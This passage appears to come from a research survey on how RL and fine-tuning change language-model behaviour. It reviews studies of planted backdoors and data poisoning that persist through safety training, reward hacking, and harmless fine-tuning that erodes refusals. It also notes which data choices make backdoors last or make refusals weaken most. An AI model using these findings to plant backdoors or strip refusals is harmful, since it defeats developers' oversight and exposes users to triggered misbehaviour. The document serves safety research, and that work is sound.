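If the difference in reward stays the same, the rate in this example passes 60 percent after ten steps, and a trait that starts in one answer in a thousand reaches half of all answers in fewer than 40 steps. But a trait that starts at exactly zero has zero covariance with reward, so it stays at zero however much reward it would have received.

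Rare traits probably grow more slowly than this in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for GRPO in which each batch adds to a behavior's log-weight (the logarithm of how heavily the model favors it) in proportion to the behavior's rate times its mean advantage over the average answer. In the example, that product is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032. For a behavior that appears in one answer in a thousand, with the same difference in reward, it is about 0.0002, or 160 times smaller. So a rare behavior grows slowly even relative to its own low rate. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects RL, illustrates similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics with a toy model.

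The report applies the idea to real training. It found that a model's state after SFT helps predict its alignment-related behavior after RL, but that the rates of such behaviors can still change dramatically during RL. Combining a behavior's rate after SFT with its advantage under the reward gave better predictions. The report also compared predicted with actual reward gains across 318 training runs.

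### The Price equation and hitchhiking traits

Evolutionary biologists know the exact formula as part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In RL, answers take the place of animals, and the factor ω takes the place of the number of offspring. The full equation has another term:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

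Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term. In biology, the transmission term covers differences between offspring and their parents. Here, it covers changes in the trait score of the same answer after the update. For behavior visible in the text, Δs is zero, because an answer that mentions cats does so whichever version of the model wrote it. The transmission term can matter for traits inside the network, since training may change how the network represents the same text.

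*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the equation for language models and tests it in three settings. The paper uses "trait hitchhiking" for the rise or fall of a trait that the reward doesn't target. It compares this to Dmitry Belyaev's breeding experiment, in which silver foxes selected only for tameness also developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations.

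Their simplest test replaced the neural network with a table of probabilities for 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of being rewarded. The researchers attached an arbitrary trait to the answers and varied how closely it correlated with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when linked to high quality and less common when linked to low quality, although the trait was not part of the reward. When no answer had the trait, its frequency did not change.

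The next test used a small Qwen model that learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D," except in one set of runs that had no hints. In the other runs, the hints were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then tested whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer.

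Some models learned to follow almost every wrong hint. This happened in one of three runs when the training hints were right half the time, in two of three when they were right 75 or 90 percent of the time, and in none when they were right 25 percent of the time or less. A running total of the covariances differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 on average, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

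The third test followed 15 features inside a model while it trained on school mathematics problems. A feature here is a pattern in the model's internal activity identified by a separate tool. The researchers trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the transmission term was zero. Across updates, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where 1 would be a perfect match. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, but most of the change happened within about five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

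The equation holds here by arithmetic, whatever made the probabilities change, because the researchers calculated ω by comparing the probability of each sampled answer before and after the update. The close matches therefore mainly show that a manageable number of samples is enough to estimate the quantities. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), a theoretical paper on selection processes, similarly treats the Price equation as accounting rather than a law of change. Soubki and colleagues agree that the equation attributes changes that have already happened and doesn't forecast a training run.

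The version with reward in place of ω does give a prediction, but it requires the covariance at every step, which changes as the model learns. The hint experiment probably illustrates this. Following a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so it raises reward at first. It lowers reward once the model can do the arithmetic, which models trained without hints learned to do with 99 percent accuracy. Whether a run ended in hint-following may have depended on which habit the model learned first, which would explain why runs with equally accurate hints ended so differently.

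### Selection and generalization

The reward-based selection rule treats each answer's probability as separately adjustable. That was true of the table with 512 prompts, but not of a neural network with shared weights. Selection determines which sampled answers RL reinforces, but how this affects prompts that RL never samples depends on generalization, and therefore on the tangent kernel.

The hint experiment involved both. Following hints was correlated with reward in training because many of the hints were right. Every hint in the tests was wrong and following it would have earned no reward, but the models still followed hints because the habit carried over from the training prompts. The covariance that Soubki and colleagues measured on the test prompts includes this carry-over because ω includes every change in probability, whatever its source. The covariance therefore can't be used to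 tell how much of the change comes from each.

For a backdoor, the distinction matters even more. When RL uses only prompts without the trigger, it applies no direct selection to the triggered behavior. It can still change that behavior through generalization. For each sampled answer, the RL update follows the gradient of that answer's log-probability, multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its score exceeds the average for that prompt. To first order, one such update changes the planted command's log-probability by

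η × advantage × (gradient for the sampled answer · gradient for the planted command)

The advantage plays the same role in RL as the residual error does in SFT. Whenever the advantage isn't zero, the update can make the planted command more or less likely, even if the command never appears in an answer. RL can't grade a behavior it never samples, so it doesn't remove the behavior directly, but the behavior may still not survive.

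Some of Zhan and colleagues' other results suggest that such indirect effects occur. When they tested the agents with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, RL raised the 30B model's rate of giving the planted command from 6 to 12 percent. With only 100 prompts, that could be chance. In the earlier version of the experiment, the 7B model's rate in the same kind of test rose from 51 to 70 percent, which is less likely to be chance. Neither run rewarded the command itself. The researchers don't know why the rate rose or whether the increase would recur.

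RL may have made the agents more decisive in issuing well-formed commands in general, including the planted one. Such positive overlap would strengthen a backdoor even if the RL data contained no examples of it. This explanation would also fit Xu and colleagues' finding that RL can change behavior on prompts outside the training data.

SFT seems to have another way of producing such changes. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT, including confusion about the date and a tendency to commit blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Removing the training examples that showed a trait was often surprisingly ineffective at eliminating it. For these two traits, they found small sets of prompts where dropping the examples made no difference, but replacing the answers with a different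 model's removed the trait.

The result is hard to explain if a trait spreads only through examples that visibly contain it. Engels and Nanda conclude that much of the effect comes from the model that wrote the answers, whose habits carry over even after filtering, though they don't know which features of the text are responsible. In RL, a model trains on its own answers, so it can't pick up another author's habits from them. This may partly explain why RL disturbs unrelated behavior less, but Engels and Nanda compared sources of SFT data and didn't test it.

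Generalization can also make selection much more powerful. *Physics of RL* analyzes a mathematical toy model of reward-seeking, where an AI system reasons explicitly about how to get a high score. A trick that works for only one kind of task is reinforced only by training on that task, but reasoning about the score can help on every task, so all of them can reinforce it if the gains carry over. In the model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer than such tricks and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. A backdoor with a rare trigger is close to the opposite case, because its behavior helps on no training task and training has few chances to strengthen or weaken it.

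Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops the subject into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that tests across different RL pipelines and models support it.

Whether generalization reaches the backdoor depends on which weights RL changes and in which direction. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai and colleagues found that the main part of the weight change in RL was rank-one, the simplest kind of change to a table of weights. This part grew along a straight line and accounted for more than 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning. RL may therefore leave most of the directions in which a network could change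 nearly untouched, including those on which a planted behavior depends.

But even a simple change can suppress a trained behavior. Pirate training also changed the 70B Llama models through a small adapter, and it suppressed the insult completely. The effect depends on whether the direction of the change overlaps with the behavior, and we can't infer that from RL's success on reasoning tasks. Zhan and colleagues measured the overlap between the backdoor gradient and clean SFT, but none of these studies measured it for an RL update. The small effect of RL on their backdoors could therefore be due to near-zero overlap or to the very small steps.

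## Does it matter when a behavior was trained?

Researchers planted the backdoors described so far shortly before trying to remove them, so the results can't show whether an older behavior would have been easier or harder to remove. The continued-reinforcement view predicts that it would be easier, while the overlap view predicts no difference if everything else is equal.

### What a fair test would hold constant

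A fair test of timing keeps the behavior and the later data the same and changes only the moment or the spacing of the original training. This is hard to arrange. Suppose a researcher plants a backdoor in one copy of a model a quarter of the way through training, and in a second copy three-quarters of the way through. If both runs end at the usual point, the first backdoor is followed by three times as much training as the second. The learning rate also usually falls during a run, so the second copy may learn the backdoor less strongly, and its later updates will be smaller. Any of these differences could explain why one backdoor persists better than the other.

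A better design would use the same learning rate at both points, train both copies until they had learned the backdoor equally strongly, and then train both for the same number of steps on the same data. If one backdoor still lasted longer, then it would matter when the backdoor was planted, presumably because the network was in a different state. To test whether the backdoor's age matters, the researcher could leave a long stretch of unrelated training between the planting and the test. But they would have to measure the gradient overlap during that stretch to check that the training wasn't pushing against the behavior.

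None of the language-model experiments on timing meets this standard in full, though some come close.

### Planting the same backdoor at different points

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. The researchers took the copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training batches and trained each, at the same learning rate, on ten batches of text that switched from English to German after a trigger. After four batches, every copy had learned the switch well, regardless of how much clean text it had already been trained on.

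This shows that timing made little difference to how quickly the network learned the behavior, but it doesn't show whether timing affected how long the behavior lasted. The researchers followed up only the last copy, which they trained on five planted batches and then about 1,000 steps of ordinary text. The backdoor faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 10 clean steps to 100 weakened it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Running the same follow-up on the two earlier copies would have been close to a fair test of whether timing affects persistence.

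The fading was also selective. Right after planting, the model sometimes switched to German after strings that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly stopped this, while the response to the real trigger declined slowly. The two responses were equally old and were followed by the same training, so age can't explain the difference. Perhaps the model had learned the response to similar strings less strongly, or perhaps ordinary text overlaps more with those strings than with the trigger.

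Souly and colleagues also varied spacing. Starting from the halfway copy, they planted the backdoor with three mixtures of clean and planted text, trained each version until it responded to the trigger almost every time, and then continued with clean text only. The backdoors faded at different rates, and one that weakened faster than another at first was the more reliable of the two after 3,000 steps. But the mixtures differed both in how often planted batches appeared and in how much planted text each batch contained, so the comparison doesn't isolate spacing. The backdoors may also have differed in strength before the clean training began, because a success rate near 100 percent can hide such differences, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' agents. With only three cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about spacing.

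Their largest experiment gives a clearer result on a narrower point. They trained models from scratch with 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions, which taught the models a backdoor: producing gibberish after a trigger. For two model sizes, they varied the amount of clean text fourfold and kept the number of planted documents the same. This made the average gap between planted documents up to four times wider, but the backdoor worked about equally well. If the behavior faded substantially during each gap, wider gaps should have weakened it. Very sparse reinforcement was evidently enough to maintain the behavior, but some planted documents probably appeared late in every run, so the experiment can't show what happens when reinforcement stops.

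### Beginning or end of fine-tuning

In a separate experiment, the same team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They put the harmful requests at the beginning of the run, at the end, or at random positions among harmless ones. When the harmful requests came first, the backdoor had mostly disappeared by the end of the run. After 100,000 harmless examples, its success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many planted examples the model had seen.

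Moving the planted examples to the beginning put all the harmless training after them, so the experiment changed the amount of later training as well as the timing. That makes the result weaker evidence for the continued-reinforcement view than it seems, even though the harmless examples neither rewarded the behavior nor contained the trigger. The harmless training also changed how the model answered ordinary prompts. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with no backdoor, its score on an easy science test fell from 95 to 50 percent, partly because it stopped answering with the letter of its chosen option. Changes this large could easily extend to triggered prompts.

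Planting at the end worked well with 100 or more planted examples, as long as the learning rate stayed constant. When the rate fell steadily during the run, planting at the end failed because the weight updates had become too small. The learning-rate schedule could therefore determine whether early or late planting works better in a comparison.

One result suggests that timing matters. Twenty planted examples were enough to create a backdoor at the beginning of the training run but not at the end, even with a constant learning rate. The model also needed fewer planted examples after 1,000 harmless examples than after 10,000. The harmless training seems to have changed the weights in a way that made the backdoor harder to learn, but Souly and colleagues don't have a good explanation for this. The result also concerns how easily a backdoor is learned, rather than whether it persists.

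The content of later training had a much clearer effect than its length. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers trained the backdoored Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, which brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. In the earlier test, 1,000 steps of training on ordinary text, or about a million sequences, weakened the backdoor only slowly. The two procedures differed in other ways, including the optimizer, but the most likely reason for the contrast is that training a model to answer German in English directly counteracts switching to German.

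### Backdoors from pretraining

By the time a model reaches its users, a behavior planted in pretraining is older and has been through more stages of training than one planted in fine-tuning. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), a different team from Zhan's, ran the first large study of such behaviors, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent taught one of four behaviors. Three were responses to a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth was holding a false or biased belief. All the models then went through clean SFT and DPO.

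Three of the four behaviors measurably survived. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100 percent of prompts, and it persisted even when only 0.001 percent of the pretraining text was planted. Compliance with harmful requests, the behavior that later safety training most directly opposed, did not survive, although the trigger often made the model's answers incoherent. The models may never have been capable enough to learn this behavior properly. Because the planted text was always at random positions, these results don't test the effect of timing, but they do show that behaviors of the same age can differ in whether they persist.

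Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, added an RL stage. They trained three models from scratch, again with 0.1 percent planted text at random positions, and turned them into command-line agents through clean SFT, DPO and RL. They tested two triggers, a kind of text that occurs naturally and a rare string, and counted the triggered prompts on which an agent gave the planted command at least once in 32 attempts.

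| Weights in the model | Natural trigger, after RL | Rare trigger, after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In the largest model, the rate with the natural trigger was 92.0 percent after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after RL. With the rare trigger it was 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent. These rates count any success in 32 attempts, which can hide a decline, because an agent that gives a command on one attempt in ten would still give it at least once about 97 percent of the time. But the rates for the rare trigger were low enough to show a large decline, and they fell only slightly.

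The planted command hardly faded through two stages of training that never rewarded it, which fits poorly with the continued-reinforcement view. The effect of SFT is unknown, because the models couldn't show the behavior reliably until SFT had taught them the chat format. The planted documents were also spread through pretraining, so the last of them may have come shortly before SFT.

Again, other factors mattered far more than age. When Hu and colleagues changed the style of the planted documents but kept the amount of planted text, its placement and the later training the same, the largest model gave the command on only 3.2 percent of prompts with the natural trigger. In a single run with the planted text cut to 0.0005 percent, the rate with the rare trigger was 1.4 percent.

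### Documents about AI at different stages

Pretraining can also leave broader tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse after training on text about AI systems that behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights and added synthetic documents in which an AI system chose either a good or a bad action. Before any further training, the models answered multiple-choice questions about similar situations. A model trained without these documents chose the bad action 45 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a model trained on documents showing bad actions and 9 percent for one trained on documents showing good actions.

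The benefit of the good documents largely survived SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on the bad documents throughout its training ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

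They also varied when the documents appeared in training. One version spread them through all of pretraining and midtraining, a final phase on higher-quality text. Another added them only during midtraining, which was about the last 9 percent of the run, and a third added them only in an extra stage at the very end. The last two versions used the same 500 million tokens of synthetic text and went through the same SFT and DPO, so comparing them is the closest thing to a fair test of timing in this area.

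Before SFT, inserting documents later in training changed the models' choices more. This could be a recency effect, but the late documents were also followed by less training, and they made up half of the text in the final stage instead of about 1 percent. After SFT and DPO, the pattern was less clear. The model trained on good documents throughout chose the bad action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the model trained on them only at the end. The first model was trained on about ten times as much synthetic text, so this small gap isn't evidence that early training lasts better. Inserting bad documents late could leave a model worse behaved even after SFT and DPO, while including them throughout had the opposite effect. Timing may explain this difference, but the amount of text also changed, and the researchers trained each version only once.

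In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less persistence. The researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini on roughly 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad documents, then used SFT and RL to train them on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The effects of the bad documents tended to disappear after this reasoning training. In realistic conversations, neither model behaved consistently better than the other, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set of documents. Tests of the models as agents showed no significant difference on average.

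The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. OpenAI's models still differed in the expected order after RL on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, though by less. The differences disappeared mainly in tests that didn't resemble the documents, and Tice and colleagues ran nothing comparable to OpenAI's agent tests. For the later training, Tice and colleagues used SFT and DPO with some safety examples, while OpenAI used reasoning training without any and had its models reason before answering. OpenAI's model was also much more capable.

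Either study's result could therefore be due to the kind of later training or to how much the tests differed from the documents. OpenAI inserted the documents at only one point in training and leaves other points to future work. Its researchers think the behavior might last better through RL if the documents were inserted earlier, the opposite of what we would expect if behavior simply faded with age.

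RL could make the order of training stages matter even if a behavior's age has no effect of its own. In Geodesic's toy model, when two behaviors earn the same top reward, RL steadily widens the lead of the one that was more common at the start. A habit acquired before RL can therefore grow during RL, while the same habit acquired afterwards is not reinforced in this way. The advantage may be temporary if the rewards differ. In the example, an honest solution succeeds 80 percent of the time and a cheat always succeeds. A model that starts out rarely cheating learns the honest solution first, but shifts to cheating with enough further training.

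### Critical learning periods

The strongest evidence that timing matters comes from image recognition. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) compared neural networks with young animals, whose sight can be permanently impaired if something obstructs it early in life. They trained a network to recognize objects in blurred pictures, then switched to clear pictures for another 160 epochs (passes through the data). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network did not fully recover, and its final error rate was up to three times normal.

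They then kept the blur at 40 epochs and changed only when it began. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while the network was still learning quickly. The same blur did little or no harm when it began later. This experiment comes closer to isolating timing than any of the language-model experiments.

The result is a problem for both views in their simplest forms. Nothing rewarded the network for ignoring fine detail after the pictures became clear, yet the effects of ignoring it earlier remained. The same training also had different effects at different times, which shouldn't happen if timing never matters. The experiment shows that early training can limit what a network learns later, but it doesn't measure whether a behavior survives. A network can lose some of its ability to learn without keeping every habit it once had.

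The kind of early training also mattered. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, perhaps because a network learns nothing about pictures from noise but learns from blurred ones that pictures contain no fine detail.

Part of the effect seems to come from the learning rate. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a learning rate that fell by 3 percent each epoch, so a network that saw blurred pictures for 100 epochs began recovering at about a twentieth of the original rate. Resetting the rate to its starting value removed most of the lasting damage. It also eliminated a related problem, in which a network does worse after starting on a small part of the data. The schedule can't be the whole explanation,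 because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate. The reset also helped less when only some categories of pictures had been blurred.

The rest may work through gradients. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found critical periods in networks whose layers only multiply and add, and showed that these periods depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data. Unlike the two-weight model, these networks have several layers, so early training can change the tangent kernel, and with it how later examples affect the network's outputs. If this is the mechanism, the overlap view is compatible with critical periods, as long as it accounts for overlap throughout training.

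### Forgetting examples seen early

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) studied how models forget examples that later training doesn't repeat. They added a few examples at a chosen step, continued training without them, and tested how easily an outsider could tell that the model had trained on them. For an image network that saw the examples ten times in one batch, the test remained very accurate for many epochs and fell to about 65 percent precision after ten epochs, or roughly 50,000 steps. In a speech model, traces of phrases it had seen 20 times weakened considerably within 10,000 steps. A small language model gradually forgot random strings of tokens whether it had seen them once or 100 times.

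This is probably the best evidence for the continued-reinforcement view. The later data was ordinary and did not obviously conflict with the added examples, but the memories still faded once the examples stopped appearing.

But the researchers also found that models do not forget when training is deterministic, meaning that nothing in it varies at random from run to run. This suggests that lack of reinforcement alone does not cause forgetting. Jagielski and colleagues propose that randomness causes it, because each random choice, such as the order of the examples, moves the weights slightly, and after enough steps these movements may hide the trace of a single example. If so, forgetting depends on how much noisy training the model has had since the example last appeared, and time has no separate effect. Models also may not forget a backdoor this way if they have learned it much more strongly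 than one random string.

Some examples are also easier to forget than others. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, found that networks repeatedly forget some training examples and never forget others, and that different kinds of network forget much the same examples. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes work by Maini and colleagues in which fine-tuning erased noisy examples quickly and atypical ones slowly. Overlap might explain this. Training on correctly labeled pictures works against a wrong label on a similar picture, as in Ren's experiment, whereas an unusual picture has few similar ones to interfere with it.

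### Reversion toward pretraining

Behavior learned in pretraining can outlast behavior learned later in fine-tuning, so age alone does not determine what fades first. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that aligned models, when trained further, tended to lose their alignment and return to the way they had behaved after pretraining. Performance on the alignment data fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The tendency to revert, which the researchers call elasticity, was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

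The proposed explanation is a theorem about dataset size. If a model fits a large pretraining dataset and an alignment dataset k times smaller, training it on a little data of a third kind makes it fit both slightly worse, but its fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast. With a pretraining dataset 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast.

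The theorem treats the model as fitting all three datasets at once, so its result would be the same if the alignment data had come first. It predicts an effect of quantity, though it may not describe real training well, because real training is sequential. The experiments can't separate quantity from order, because pretraining always came first and was always much larger. A researcher could separate them by training a model on a small dataset first and a large one second, then checking which it returned to. Overlap could also explain the results, since almost any further training on text reinforces some of what a model learned in pretraining.

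A small test by the researchers who planted the fifteen backdoors suggests that a model can retain something small that it learned recently. They worried that pirate training removed the backdoors only because the backdoors were new, while the model's other abilities had built up throughout its training. So they had Llama 3.1 8B memorize the answers to MMLU, a general knowledge test, and then applied pirate training to all its weights. The model forgot very little, and although it forgot more at a somewhat higher learning rate, it still kept most of the answers.

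Recent training is therefore not always fragile. However, the test changed what the model was taught but not when it was taught. Memorizing answers may also require only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. The researchers did not try a more complex skill such as mathematics, because it would have been hard to separate forgetting from the damage caused by imitating another model's answers.

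## Are safety behaviors as protected as planted triggers?

Developers want a model to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly in every setting, while a backdoor only has to respond to one rare trigger, such as an exact string of characters. Harmfulness is a matter of degree, as political leaning was in the Gemma experiment, and a harmful request usually looks much like an ordinary one. The tangent kernel between harmful and harmless requests is therefore probably large. If so, the overlap view predicts that later training on everyday tasks will disturb safety behaviors more than it disturbs backdoors.

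Refusals differ less from backdoors than honesty does. A model refuses only when a request seems harmful, so refusal is a kind of triggered behavior. Harmless training data contains no harmful requests, so the data overlap is zero for refusals, as it is for backdoors. Any difference in how long refusals and backdoors last must come from gradient overlap or from how strongly the model learned them.

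### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over the Alpaca instruction dataset. They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions before and after this training. The share of answers that GPT-4 graded as most harmful rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Training on Dolly, a similar dataset, weakened refusals somewhat less. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened them more.

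Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that being helpful may conflict with being harmless. The second explanation amounts to negative gradient overlap, since training on thousands of examples that answer the user could make a model less likely to refuse. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, and 1,000 examples did no better. Safety examples should help under either explanation.

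Cao, Lyu and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in November 2026, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with between 8 and 32 billion weights, using only harmless training data. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

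How much training weakened refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. Among the adapter-trained versions of seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases, Dolly in 18 and a collection of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after the mathematics training. Adjusting all the weights weakened refusals more than training an adapter did.

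These differences are roughly what we would expect from the output formula. An Alpaca prompt requests a list or an explanation in much the same words as a harmful request might, and its target answer complies immediately. A word problem about apples shares less with a harmful request, so the kernel should be smaller. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after adapter training on GSM8K, although the same problems left that model's refusals intact in the experiment by Cao and colleagues. The training recipe may explain the disagreement. Chance can also matter, because runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed by as much as 26 points.

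Llama 3.1 8B also allows a rough comparison with a backdoor. In the 2026 replication of the sleeper-agent experiment, ordinary SFT on Alpaca prompts failed to remove the triggered insult from either version of this model. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, 200 steps of training on general or coding instructions raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0.7 percent to between 34 and 59 percent. The model's refusals therefore eroded under training similar to what the backdoor survived, as the overlap view predicts.

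The comparison has weaknesses. The replication used target answers from another model instead of Alpaca's own. It had also planted the insult by training all the model's weights on tens of millions of tokens, so the insult may have been stronger than the refusals. Backdoors also don't always survive later training. In Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, 3,000 steps of training on clean bug fixes removed most of the planted command. A direct test would plant a backdoor in a model that already refuses harmful requests, match the two behaviors for strength, and track both through the same later training.

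### Does similarity between datasets predict the damage?

If gradient overlap is responsible, it should be possible to predict which harmless examples will weaken refusals. He, Xia and Henderson tried this with Llama-2-7B-Chat in *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024). One of their methods estimated how much a training step on each harmless example would raise the probability of harmful answers, which is the first-order rule with compliance as the behavior. The other compared the model's internal activity on harmless and harmful examples. For each method, they trained the model on the 100 highest-ranked examples and tested it on 520 harmful instructions.

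| Training data | Harmful answers, Alpaca | Harmful answers, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by internal activity | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The selected examples looked harmless, yet training on either set of 100 from Alpaca led to about twice as many harmful answers as training on the whole dataset. With Dolly, only the examples chosen by gradient did more damage than the whole dataset, and results varied widely between runs. The amount of later training is evidently a poor guide to how much of a safety behavior will survive.

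A simpler gradient ranking failed when He and colleagues considered only the overlap with harmful answers. Training on the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples led to harmful answers 53.1 percent of the time, compared with 46.6 percent for the highest-ranked. The ranking worked only when it also took refusals into account, which brought the rate for the lowest-ranked examples down to 3.8 percent. Overlap with harmful answers was not enough because whether a model refuses depends on how likely a refusal is relative to a harmful answer. A training step can make a harmful answer slightly less likely and still weaken the refusal, if it lowers the probability of refusing even more.

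Similarity also seems to matter when developers choose the safety data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching Llama 2 models without safety training to refuse harmful requests, then training them on another task. The safety examples were the most similar to the later task, the least similar, or random. Refusals learned from similar examples were usually less durable. The largest gap appeared after a 13-billion-parameter model learned to summarize conversations, when 80.3 percent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe with the similar safety data and 70.0 percent with the dissimilar data.

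Part of that gap probably existed before the later training. The 13-billion-weight models that learned from similar examples started out less safe, with 16.7 percent unsafe answers compared with 10.3 percent, averaged over the tasks. The 7-billion-weight models started almost level, and their gaps after harmless training were 3 to about 7 points. Random safety data sometimes gave the worst results. The amount of safety data also mattered, since the smaller model gave 32.3 percent unsafe answers after Alpaca if it had learned from all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples, compared with 39.7 percent if it had learned from the 5,000 least similar ones.

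Similarity only determines how strongly later examples affect the refusals. The later examples here all taught the model to do what the user asked, so greater similarity weakened the refusals more instead of making them sturdier.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, dispute the importance of gradient conflict. They fine-tuned safety-trained models separately on three sets of 100 harmless examples: ones whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, ones whose gradients conflicted little, and random ones. All three sets weakened refusals to a similar degree. Across their experiments, models that had given almost no unsafe answers did so up to 85.7 percent of the time after training on 100 harmless examples, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent. They conclude that a few outliers with conflicting gradients can break safety but aren't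 necessary to break it.

If ranking training examples by gradient overlap makes little difference, outliers probably aren't what weakens refusals, but gradient overlap still could be. When nearly every instruction-following example pushes the model a little toward answering, any 100 of them will have about the same effect. The ranking could also be quite noisy if it is made before the later training begins, because a strongly learned refusal has a very small gradient at that point.

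Guo and colleagues offer an alternative explanation based on curvature. They measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to changes in different groups of weights. Safety training lowered this sensitivity roughly a hundredfold in most layers. After 100 harmless examples, it rose 11-fold in one part of the last layer, while the same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. On this account, refusing depends on a narrow route from the model's internal recognition of harm to its output, which small updates near the output can disrupt.

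Part of the rise in sensitivity may be a symptom of the weakened refusal. The measure averages squared gradients for the refusal, which are small when the model refuses confidently and grow as it becomes less confident. Anything that weakened the refusal would therefore make it look "sharper". This doesn't explain why sensitivity rose only in the last layers and kept falling in the middle ones, so the location of the change is probably the more informative part of the finding.

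### Does the refusal disappear or stop working?

A model might comply with a harmful request because it no longer detects the harm, or because detecting it no longer leads to a refusal. To distinguish these cases, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activity, to each original model. They then applied it, without refitting, to every fine-tuned version of that model.

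In the activity at the last word or word piece of the user's request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful ones. But just before the answer began, versions that had lost refusals kept a median of only 38 percent of the original separation, compared with 87 percent for the others. The more a version's compliance had risen, the less separation remained. The requests that a model went on to answer had also moved furthest toward the harmless side.

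Safety behavior is also easy to restore. Guo and colleagues report that a few safety examples bring back refusals. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-like phrase halved unsafe answers, even without changing the weights.

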